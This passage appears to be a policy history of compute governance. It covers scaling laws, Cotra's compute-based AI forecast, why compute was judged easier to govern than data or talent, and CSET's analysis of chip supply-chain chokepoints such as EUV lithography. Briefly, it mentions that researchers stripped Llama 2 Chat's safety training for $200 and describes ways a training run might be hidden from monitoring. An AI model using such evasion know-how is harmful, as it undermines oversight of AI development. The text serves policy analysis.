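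Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute is therefore best used to train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. They attributed the earlier result partly to the smaller models that Kaplan and colleagues used and partly to the training schedule. Training makes smaller and smaller adjustments to a model as it goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run. Stopping such a run early gives a worse model than planning a short run from the start, and this distorted the estimate of how much text was worth using.

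Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with one large model, Chinchilla. The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give about 5 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give about 6 × 10²³, so the two runs used nearly the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. The researchers pointed out that they had only two comparable runs at this scale.

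Chinchilla showed that parameter count, which had been the headline figure for each new model, was a bad guide to capability. A rule based on parameters would have ranked Gopher far above Chinchilla, the better model, while one based on compute would have ranked them about equal, which is closer but still misses the difference. Text also became a more serious constraint. By Chinchilla's scaling rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needed around 4 trillion tokens and 12 to 14 times the compute that OpenAI had used. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, which makes it easier for others to use a model like it once they have a copy.

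The case for compute survived this fairly well. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with a formula of their own:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. To get closer to the floor, a developer has to increase N or D, and either one takes more compute. So although the best model that could be trained with a given amount of compute had improved, more compute still produced a better one.

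### Doing the same with less

Chinchilla was an improvement that needed almost no extra compute, and Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI had already tried to measure how fast such improvements arrive. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they counted how many operations image-recognition networks published since 2012 needed to become as accurate as AlexNet. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet, needed 44 times fewer. Algorithmic efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made chips only 11 times better over the same period. The gain would have been 30 times if AlexNet's developers had stopped training it two-thirds of the way through, when it had made nearly all of its progress. In machine translation they found a much faster gain, 61 times in three years.

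Hernandez and Brown thought these figures probably underestimated overall progress, because they measure it only after someone has built a system that can do the task. Scaling up DQN, the 2013 Atari program, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo, and the figure of 44 doesn't include that saving.

Efficiency gains help the developers running the largest experiments. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years, and estimated that the largest experiments in 2018 had 7.5 million times as much "effective compute" as those in 2012. They called this part of their paper speculative. People worried about the long-term future soon heard both numbers, which Koehler cited at the start of her interview with Hernandez on the podcast of 80,000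 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good.

A newer network can match AlexNet with 44 times fewer operations, so the two GPUs that trained AlexNet in five or six days could reach the same accuracy in about three hours, if they ran the newer network equally well. A new algorithm therefore gives the leading company a stronger model and also lets people with much less money match last year's abilities. For governance, this may not change much if the danger lies in one developer being far ahead of everyone else, since the leader has the more efficient algorithms too. It matters more if the danger lies in a particular ability, such as finding security holes in software, because each gain in efficiency lets more people have it.

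### Compute as a clock

The forecast that relied most heavily on compute was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It estimated when "transformative AI" (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report grew out of Cotra's conversations with the safety researcher Paul Christiano and with Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's post on compute growth and the scaling-law paper. She posted it on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked readers not to share its key charts without the rest of the report.

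Cotra turned the question of when such AI would arrive into two others. How many operations would it take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020? And in what year could somebody afford that many? For the first, she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and considered six ways to estimate how much computation had gone into making one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, listed them in a 2022 summary with her central estimates:

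| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as fast as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
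| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, so even the lifetime anchor was about 30,000 times larger.

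The three neural network anchors come from one formula:

training operations = F × H × (number of horizons)

F is the number of operations the model performs to process what a person processes in a second, which Cotra put at around 10¹⁶. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The number of horizons needed grows with the number of parameters. A model may need feedback only on the next word to learn to write a grammatical sentence, but it might need feedback on years of work to learn to run a research program. Cotra thought any value of H from one second to several years was plausible, and she called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

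For the second question, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run would rise to at most 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. From these assumptions she estimated about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She settled on 2050 as her median.

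Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that Cotra's forecast was the one he found "most informative", with some caveats. He and Cotra worked for the same foundation, so his endorsement was not independent, but his blog introduced the method to many people who would not have read the 200-page draft.

Cotra thought compute was the bottleneck because many of the algorithms behind recent successes were decades old and had started to work well only when researchers got more compute. Epoch AI also gives Amodei and Hernandez's reason, that compute is easy to measure. That is a good reason to build a model around compute, but it is not evidence that compute limits AI progress.

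Cotra's forecast suggested that governments could use compute to change when transformative AI arrives. If better algorithms and cheaper chips each double the effective compute a dollar buys every two and a half years, together they double it every 15 months. Once spending has reached its ceiling, making compute twice as expensive therefore delays transformative AI by about 15 months, and making it ten times as expensive delays it by about four years. On Cotra's assumptions, even very severe controls on chips would delay it by only a few years.

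### Necessary, sufficient, expensive

People who relied on this work often treated three claims as one. The first is that nobody can build the most capable AI of the day without a great deal of compute. The second is that anybody with enough compute will be able to build it using known methods. The third is that an ability stays expensive after somebody first reaches it.

As the first of the strategists' four premises implies, governance through compute requires that compute be necessary for capable AI, but it doesn't require that compute be sufficient. Governments control uranium, although uranium alone doesn't make a bomb. If compute were also sufficient, growth in compute would predict capability, and a legal limit on operations could stand in for a limit on danger. Chinchilla and Gopher are evidence against the strict version of the sufficiency claim, since they were trained with nearly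 the same compute but differed considerably in capability.

The experiments of 2020 mostly tested whether more compute is enough to improve AI, not whether it is necessary. Kaplan, Brown and their colleagues held the method roughly fixed and found that results improved as they added compute. This doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs much less compute. The evidence that compute is necessary was Sutton's history, in which the winners kept being the ones who used more of it, and the argument that the richest developers can adopt a good algorithm as easily as anyone else and then run it on more chips. I think that argument is right as long as ideas spread quickly. A small team that kept a 44-fold improvement in efficiency to itself could match a rival with 44 times its chips.

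A government can find out when a dangerous ability first appears, or make its first developers careful, even if the ability later takes much less compute to train. Keeping the ability from a hostile state permanently would require the compute needed to stay high, and the efficiency measurements suggest that it won't. If algorithms for dangerous abilities improved as fast as those for image recognition, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take an eighth as many four years later and a sixty-fourth as many after eight years. At the rate Hernandez and Brown found for translation, it would take less than a two-hundredth as many after four years. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Denying a rival the chips would then delay it by some years, and the government would need a plan for using that time.

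## What made compute look easier to govern than data, talent or ideas?

AI developers need data, talent and ideas as well as compute. A government that wanted to slow developers down, or just to know what they were doing, could try to act on any of these inputs. Strategists favored compute largely because they thought the others would be much harder to control.

### How the comparison developed

Hwang wrote in the conclusion of his March 2018 paper on hardware that the hardware industry is more centralized than software and data, easier to monitor and less able to evade regulation. Most efforts to govern AI at the time consisted of ethical principles for companies and researchers, which he expected to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology. He also thought control over data might matter less in future because developers were learning to replace data with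 compute. A game-playing program can generate its own examples by playing against itself, and a robot can practice in a simulation instead of a warehouse.

But he warned that the advantage of hardware "may not be permanent". New methods that learn from a few examples, or transfer knowledge between tasks, might reduce the need for compute. Dependence on hardware would give people a reason to develop such methods, so a government that controlled chips tightly might help make chips less important.

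Dafoe cited Hwang's paper that August, when he listed compute, talent, data, insight and money as the likely key inputs to AI progress. He wanted researchers to measure how much of each input companies and countries, especially China, had and to build forecasts from the numbers. In that part of his agenda, he did not rank the inputs by how easily a government could control them.

In *Export Control Reform Implementation*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Buchanan (2019) compared data, algorithms and compute as targets for export controls, the rules that require a license to sell a technology abroad. Companies already guarded their data, he testified, and governments had better tools than export controls for protecting it, such as classification and contracts. Researchers posted new algorithms online, and decades of government attempts to control the export of computer code had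 usually failed. Computers were easier to manage because they are physical objects. He thought that if any export controls could help with AI, they would be controls on hardware, and that they would work only if US allies joined in.

By June 2021 the idea had reached people whose main concern was AI risk. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected project suggestions from GovAI researchers. In the entry on compute, Markus Anderljung called compute "a very promising node". Powerful AI systems would probably need huge amounts of compute in the near term, and compute uses energy, takes up space and comes from a very concentrated supply chain.

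Lennart Heim, the engineer who recalculated the growth of training compute that year, pointed out that supercomputer centers are often the size of football fields and need a great deal of electricity and cooling water. A few cloud companies own much of the compute, and they rent out some of the best chips, such as Google's TPUs, but don't sell them. Heim also found more agreement about what to do with compute than about other parts of AI governance. People wanted to restrict less cautious developers' access to it, though they had not agreed on particular policies. He based this on some early research and conversations with people in the field, so it mostly reflects the views of a small circle.

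In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues reduced these points to four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They credited Hwang as among the first to point out compute's role in governing AI, and Heim and Anderljung were among the paper's main authors, so it was largely a fuller version of the same argument.

Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other inputs, and against the finished model:

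| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They gave reasons for these ratings but no rule for assigning them, and another group might well have rated some inputs a step higher or lower. The ratings leave out money, the fifth input on Dafoe's list, although banks already track it and governments already freeze it.

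### Could anyone have seen GPT-3 from outside?

Outsiders can detect a big cluster of AI chips much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which are only information. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster Amazon had announced with 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Eight of these chips and their server draw about 10 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, about as much power as 20,000 American homes use.

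The models that existed when the strategists first made this argument were much smaller. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, on Nvidia's V100 chips. If the run took 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the cluster had to perform roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A V100 can in theory perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI training, and chips in a large training run might achieve a quarter of that:

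3 × 10²³ operations ÷ (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds × 3.1 × 10¹³ operations per second) ≈ 3,700 chips

That is about 4,000 chips. Each draws up to 300 watts, so together they draw up to 1.2 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling bring the total to roughly 2 megawatts. The 30 days and the quarter of peak speed are assumptions, so the real figures could easily be half or double these.

Anyone outside the data center is very unlikely to have been able to spot GPT-3's training run. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Training GPT-3 would have used about 2 percent of the power of one of them. A satellite photograph would show the same building with or without the training run. Most large data centers mainly hold ordinary computers, so even finding the right building would prove little. OpenAI could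 also have halved the power by using half as many chips for twice as long.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, so Microsoft knew about the chips and the electricity, and Nvidia would normally know where it had sent several thousand of its most expensive products. In 2020, compute was therefore detectable mostly through the records of a few suppliers, and much less through floor space or cooling water. That is still an advantage over algorithms, which need no supplier, but a government can use those records only if the suppliers cooperate or the law requires them to report.

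The largest training runs grew quickly afterward and chips got much faster, so the largest runs became easier to detect while any particular ability became easier to reproduce unnoticed. Sastry and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 30 percent of peak speed, that would occupy a 25-megawatt cluster of 20,000 H100s for about 39 days, and someone watching for clusters of that size might have noticed. But the same cluster, running just as efficiently, would get through GPT-3's training in 14 hours. Repeating GPT-3 in 30 days would take only about 400 of the chips, drawing half a megawatt before cooling.

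Strategists worried that even a large training run could be hidden in two ways. A state could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, though this would cost more, and Sastry and colleagues knew of nobody who had done it with an AI supercomputer. A developer could also split a training run among many small sites, so that none of them stood out. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered training across huge numbers of scattered machines technically infeasible, but they expected better methods of communication between chips to make some splitting possible.

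### Keeping people out

Compute is excludable because a chip's owner can refuse others access or unplug the chip. It is also rival, meaning that while one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Ideas and data have neither property once they are public, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. For example, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

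AI software is even harder to control, because the companies that write it often want everyone to have it and so will not spend money to prevent copying. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, explained that private companies gave away the general-purpose programs researchers used to build AI systems because outsiders improved the software for free, new employees arrived already trained in it, and it helped sell the companies' other products. Flynn saw a better case for controlling narrow products, such as surveillance software, because their makers already want to prevent copying, but thought existing rules covered them.

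Governments can keep people out with visas, but civil liberties rightly limit what else they can do to restrict talent. Controls on researchers could also drive away the ones a country wants, and Flynn pointed out that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. Employees can also refuse to take part in a project. Google's staff protested Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and the company withdrew from it. Sastry and colleagues concluded that talent might be more useful as a means of governing AI than as a target.

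Trained models are a middle case, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it but can't get the parameters back if somebody steals or publishes them. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so controlling the chips used in training does little to stop people from using a stolen model.

A single supplier's refusal may not exclude a buyer for long. In early 2021, Amazon's cloud business cut off Parler, a social network that some of the people who stormed the US Capitol had used to organize. Parler was back online with another host about a month later. In their entry on compute, Anderljung and Carlier took this as a sign that customers would move to less strict providers. But Parler needed only ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies could offer. A developer who needed thousands of linked AI chips would have had far fewer suppliers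 to choose from.

Gaming chips, such as the two that trained AlexNet, were a harder problem. Sastry and colleagues accepted that a developer could in principle link many of them together, and that the loss of performance might not deter a determined one. The loss would be considerable for the largest language models, because their chips must constantly exchange results. A government could control gaming chips too, but that would interfere with a product that millions of people buy. AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Because controls on compute cover so few chips, they can place little burden on everyone else, but they also miss some of the chips a developer could use.

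Regulating chips, whichever ones are chosen, does not deal with harmful systems that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a third of GPT-3's total. It is a useful scientific tool, but it shows that a specialized program trained on good data can outdo people at an important task with modest compute, and another program of that size might help to design a pathogen. Harmful changes to an existing model can take even less. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues conceded that compute governance could not reliably address such cases and that governments would need other rules for them.

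### Counting

Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and have published speeds, memory sizes and connection rates. People are much harder to measure. Citation counts favor older researchers and some fields over others, and hardly anyone would use them to predict who will have the next good idea. Data falls in between, since anyone who holds a dataset can count the words in it, but the count is a poor measure of how useful they are.

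Even measurements of compute depend on conventions. The V100's figure of 125 trillion operations a second assumes reduced-precision arithmetic. At the older standard of 32 bits per number, the chip performs only about 16 trillion, and the calculation for GPT-3 would then give nearly 30,000 chips when there were probably around 4,000. A rule that limits the number of operations therefore has to specify what counts as one. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field still had no fully standardized way to measure training compute.

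A careful regulator could solve problems like these, though no way of counting operations would capture the difference in ability between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Few suppliers

Rifles share the detectability, excludability and quantifiability of AI chips, but many governments have failed to control them because there are so many makers and sellers. The case for compute therefore rests heavily on the fourth property, a concentrated supply chain in which one company may be the only supplier at a given step. Sastry and colleagues treated concentration as strengthening the other three properties. Chips are easier to track when they all leave one company's factories, and refusing to sell them is more effective when the buyer has no other seller.

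Concentration also differs from the other properties because it can change. A chip will always take up space, but the number of companies that can make a good one depends on investment, skill and politics. Controls affect all of these, because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

Export controls on chips had arguably backfired already. Flynn described how US controls stopped Intel from shipping its Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. China used processors of its own design instead, and within a year and a half the machine was the fastest in the world, a position it held for two years. The Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. Flynn noted that the factory that made the replacement chips may have used imported equipment, and concluded that controls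 on chips would backfire unless controls on the machines for making them came first.

The TaihuLight is a single case, and China had wanted its own chip industry long before it, so the controls may only have sped up that effort. Building one good supercomputer also falls far short of supplying a whole economy with AI chips. Still, the case showed that concentration could weaken in response to the policies that relied on it. A commentary from CSET described four possible futures for AI. In one, the United States keeps its lead in talent and software but falls behind in hardware because China's investment in AI chips pays off.

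### Chips and uranium

People who wanted to govern compute often compared it with uranium, because governments have kept nuclear weapons rare partly by controlling a physical material. The CSET commentary opened with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international authority that would manage nuclear materials and carry out inspections. Tension with the Soviet Union prevented its adoption, a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes the United States and China will agree to rules for chips.

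Sastry and colleagues compared compute with uranium in more detail. Making and running AI chips takes large, expensive plants, as enriching uranium does. An AI chip resembles a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data center resembles the plant that houses many of them. Inspectors could measure a cluster's speed much as they can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Nuclear experts also speak of "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough material for one bomb. The equivalent for a cluster is the shortest time in which it could train a given model, which would be those 39 days for the 20,000 H100s above and a model of GPT-4's size. Chips even look easier to govern in one respect, because they have fewer suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making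 advanced chips depend on a single company.

Chips are not radioactive, though, so customs officers can't find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. A larger difference is that a bomb design is of little use without the material, whereas anyone can use a published AI model without the compute it took to train it. This is probably the worst flaw in the comparison, because a single leak could defeat even a perfect system for controlling training compute.

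Civilian use also makes chips harder to govern than uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, so an inspector can tell a good deal about an enrichment plant's purpose from its product. The same chips could train a translation program or a dangerous model, and companies in nearly every industry want them. Strict control of chips would therefore cost far more than strict control of highly enriched uranium, which few businesses need.

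Unlike enriched uranium, chips also go out of date within a few years. This helps a government that wants to deny them to a rival, because it can stop new sales and let the rival's stock gradually fall behind without recovering the chips it has already sold. But the amount of computation a rival needs for any given ability falls as well. The number of operations needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the rough quantity for a bomb, a number that depends on physics and stays fairly stable. If it had fallen as fast, a little over half a kilogram would have been enough after seven years, and inspectors would have had to look for much smaller thefts every year.

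Nuclear controls have a mixed record. Sastry and colleagues noted that nobody has ever carried out an act of nuclear terrorism, and partly credited the controls, but also that North Korea got its weapons partly through illegal networks. Governments built the controls over decades, mostly in reaction to crises. The nuclear comparison is good evidence that states can restrict a dangerous technology through a physical input, but weak evidence that they could do it quickly, or in advance, with something that is also a commercial product.

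### From the easiest input to the best lever

Even if compute compares favorably on all these points, that shows only that it is the easiest input to govern. Whether governing it is the best way to make AI safer depends on what the controls would achieve. Sastry and colleagues wrote that their arguments for the feasibility of compute governance did not establish that it was necessary. They added that in most industries governments regulate the product, by banning sales of unsafe goods or making manufacturers pay for harm.

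They gave two reasons why rules on AI use would not be enough. Copies of a model run on so few chips that no regulator could find them all, especially after a theft. Some harms also spread far beyond the place where the model runs, and a system that designs a new pathogen has to succeed only once. No fine could make up for such a catastrophe, so if such models are likely, it makes sense to act before anyone trains one. Courts can deal with harms such as fraud afterward, and Sastry and colleagues recommended compute controls only for risks that governments have to prevent in advance.

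A comparison of inputs also leaves out the companies that combine them. Only tens of organizations were developing AI at the frontier when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and they have offices, directors and bank accounts. A government can regulate those on its own territory directly, as it does banks, and use information about compute mainly to check their reports and find companies that haven't reported. It has no such authority over developers abroad, where the supply of chips may be one of the few things it can influence. The argument for governing compute was therefore stronger for foreign policy than for domestic regulation.

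Anderljung and Carlier's entry on compute named three situations in which even good compute governance would probably not lead to a good outcome. Small amounts of compute might be enough to do a lot of harm, developers might be able to spread their computing so widely that nobody could trace it, or most of the harm might come from governments that make their own chips. Each is a claim about where the danger lies, so a strategist could accept the whole table and still reject compute as a lever because of any one of them.

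The four properties also support different policies. A government that only wants to know who is training large models needs to find and count big clusters. Reporting is a small burden, so developers have little reason to hide or move elsewhere. A government that wants to deny compute to somebody must be able to exclude them, and there must be few other sellers. Denial gives its target a strong reason to make chips, smuggle them or learn to do without them, and each of these weakens the control. In 2021, Heim's contacts mostly agreed about restriction, which weakens the properties it depends on more than reporting does. They also wanted to restrict the less cautious developers in particular, but a government cannot identify those developers by examining chips.

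## Where did the think tanks find chokepoints, and what did they want done with them?

A government can deny chips to a rival only if the rival can neither buy them from someone else nor make them itself. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at CSET, the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch, studied how far China could do either. Saif Khan wrote or co-wrote most of the papers, including one with Carrick Flynn, who had argued against controlling AI software.

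### Walking the supply chain

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) applied the method most fully in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Making a single chip can take more than 1,000 steps and involve 70 border crossings, so they grouped the steps into design, fabrication and packaging, and listed the design software, licensed pieces of existing designs, machines and materials these need. For each group they estimated its share of the industry's value, each country's share of the market, and how good Chinese firms were at it. They looked for chokepoints, which they defined as things that advanced chips require, that only firms in the United States and allied countries made, and that Chinese firms made badly or not at all.

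| Step | Share of the chain's value | Largest shares of the step | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Machines for fabs | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |
| Silicon wafers | 2.5% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
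| Machines for packaging and testing | 2.4% | Japan 44%, US 23% | 9% |
| Design software | 1.5% | US 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed designs | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |

A country's share of the whole chain was the average of its shares of each step, weighted by the step's value. The United States had 39 percent, its allies in Asia and Europe 53 percent, and China 6 percent.

The steps that add the most value are not always the best chokepoints. Design software adds very little value, but nobody can lay out billions of transistors without it, and American firms sell nearly all of it. Packaging adds six times as much, but China is stronger there than at any other step. The table also makes the frontier look less concentrated than it is, because it combines old and new products. Fabrication looks fairly evenly spread among several countries, but by 2021 only three companies made the most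 advanced logic chips, the type that does calculations.

Khan and colleagues relied partly on judgment. They rated Chinese firms' abilities themselves and assigned each company to the country of its headquarters, so a TSMC fab in China counts as Taiwanese. Researchers in Europe followed nearly the same steps in *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (2021) and ended by asking what China's position meant for Europe. The report was a joint project of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, and Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank now called interface.

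### Ninety-four chipmakers, then three

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper for the Brookings Institution in Washington, counted how many companies could make chips at each process node or a newer one:

| Node | Year of first mass production | Chipmakers able to work at this node or below | Chinese chipmakers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
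| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The count includes companies that only planned to reach a node. When the paper came out, TSMC and Samsung were making 5 nm chips, while Intel hoped to do so within several years.

Companies dropped out because each generation of fab cost more, and a company had to sell more chips to pay for it. A leading fab now cost over $10 billion. Khan and Flynn estimated that machines accounted for as much as 80 percent of that, though the US industry's figure was 57 percent. The machine makers were even more concentrated than the fabs. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held more than 90 percent of the market, and Chinese firms produced about 2 percent of the world's machines. China was spending heavily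 on fabs but filling them with imported equipment.

### Printing with light

The CSET researchers repeatedly singled out lithography machines. A fab builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, one machine lays a thin film of material on a silicon wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. The lithography machine shines light onto the photoresist through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The parts that the light hits dissolve, and etching machines then cut the pattern into the film below. The fab cleans and flattens the surface before starting the next layer. Because lithography sets the pattern, it does the most to determine how small the transistors can be.

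Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The industry went from light of 365 nanometers to 248 and then 193. Immersion machines draw finer lines with 193-nanometer light by putting water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers. Khan and colleagues considered immersion machines capable of mass production down to the 7 nm node and EUV necessary for 5 nm. Immersion machines reach 7 nm only by exposing the same layer several times, which is slow and increases the chance of errors.

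ASML was the only company that sold EUV machines, and its only competitor in immersion machines was Nikon of Japan. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. Flynn gave its price as $116 million, and ASML sold $3.1 billion worth in 2019, or about 27 machines at that price. The company had more orders than it could fill. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography"* describes how the technology grew out of decades of work in universities, national laboratories and companies in many countries. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had invested in ASML to help it finish developing EUV.

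No other way of printing circuits could replace these machines. Electron beams can draw lines just as fine without a photomask, but they work so slowly that fabs use them mainly to make photomasks. Nanoimprint machines, which press a pattern into the wafer like a stamp, left too many defects. China's own lithography firm, SMEE, had reportedly built a 90 nm machine and announced a 28 nm one for 2021 or 2022, but Chinese fabs were not yet using even the 90 nm machine for mass production.

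Lithography machines are also easy to keep track of. They fill rooms and break easily, and the seller's engineers usually have to install them. Khan knew of no case in which a Chinese buyer had secretly moved chipmaking equipment to another fab. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, and lithography machines are much easier still, because there are millions of chips and only dozens of EUV machines a year.

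The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point*, in which the CSET analyst Will Hunt discusses the issue, starts from the exaggerated idea that one Dutch machine could take China to the front of the industry. A fab needs dozens of types of machine, and TSMC had to experiment for a long time before it could use EUV in mass production. Khan and Flynn expected Chinese fabs to need a similar period of experimentation even if they could buy the machines.

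Chinese chipmakers could not buy EUV machines. In 2019, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's license to ship one to China. The United States and its allies had not yet settled whether to go further.

### Preserving the bottleneck

Khan (2019) called lithography the primary chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips and ranked machines for depositing, etching and inspecting second. His short December brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, drew on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who had described how a state that controls a hub in an international network can use it to cut others off. Khan thought that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep China dependent on imported AI chips, but he presented this as a possibility and had yet to study its costs.

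Flynn was more definite two months later, using the TaihuLight supercomputer to argue for prioritizing controls on chipmaking machines over controls on chips. In April 2020, *AI Chips*, a long paper by Khan and Alexander Mann, explained why older chips were a poor substitute for newer ones. Khan and Mann modeled the cost of making the same number of transistors at different nodes and running them for three years. Old nodes are much more expensive by this measure, mostly because their transistors are larger and use more power. The Brookings paper appeared the same month. The survey of the supply chain followed in January 2021, along with *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a set of recommendations.

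Markus Anderljung later reduced the whole series to three claims in a list of research ideas he wrote with Carlier: China's inability to make cutting-edge chips is a bottleneck, the United States should preserve it by controlling what China needs to make such chips, and it should use the bottleneck to monitor or restrict what China does with the chips it buys.

Khan and Flynn estimated that Chinese firms had 15.2 percent of the world's fab capacity when measured in wafers, the usual method, but only 3.0 percent when measured in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced fabs. If Chinese firms lost all their capacity at 45 nm and below, their share of wafers would fall by less than a third, to 10.6 percent, while their share of transistors would fall by more than nine-tenths, to 0.2 percent.

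The 0.2 percent figure depends on the assumption that the machines already in Chinese fabs would wear out and that Chinese engineers could not keep them running without the suppliers. It does not measure how likely this was. Khan and Flynn thought the assumption reasonable because repairing and reselling used machines was a large and difficult business, but they didn't say how long the decline would take. They also treated each fab as if it made only its most advanced product, even if that product was still being planned.

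The headline figures leave out the advanced fabs that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and others ran in China. When Khan and Flynn counted by location, China had 6.1 percent of the world's transistor capacity, and controls that spared the foreign owners would have cut this by a little under half, to 3.3 percent.

### Where to draw the line

Khan and Flynn wanted their controls to start at 45 nm. By January 2021, Khan called this the boldest option and thought a line at 28 or 16 nm would hold up better. His comparison sets out what each line would achieve:

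| Controls cover machines for | Cost of the best chips still open to China, compared with 5 nm | Projected Chinese purchases affected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm and below | under 2 times | none |

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already had plenty of 40 nm capacity, so a ban at 45 nm would do little to stop it from making such chips in the near term. It would also cost the machine makers the most. China had only a little capacity at 28 nm and almost none at 16 nm.

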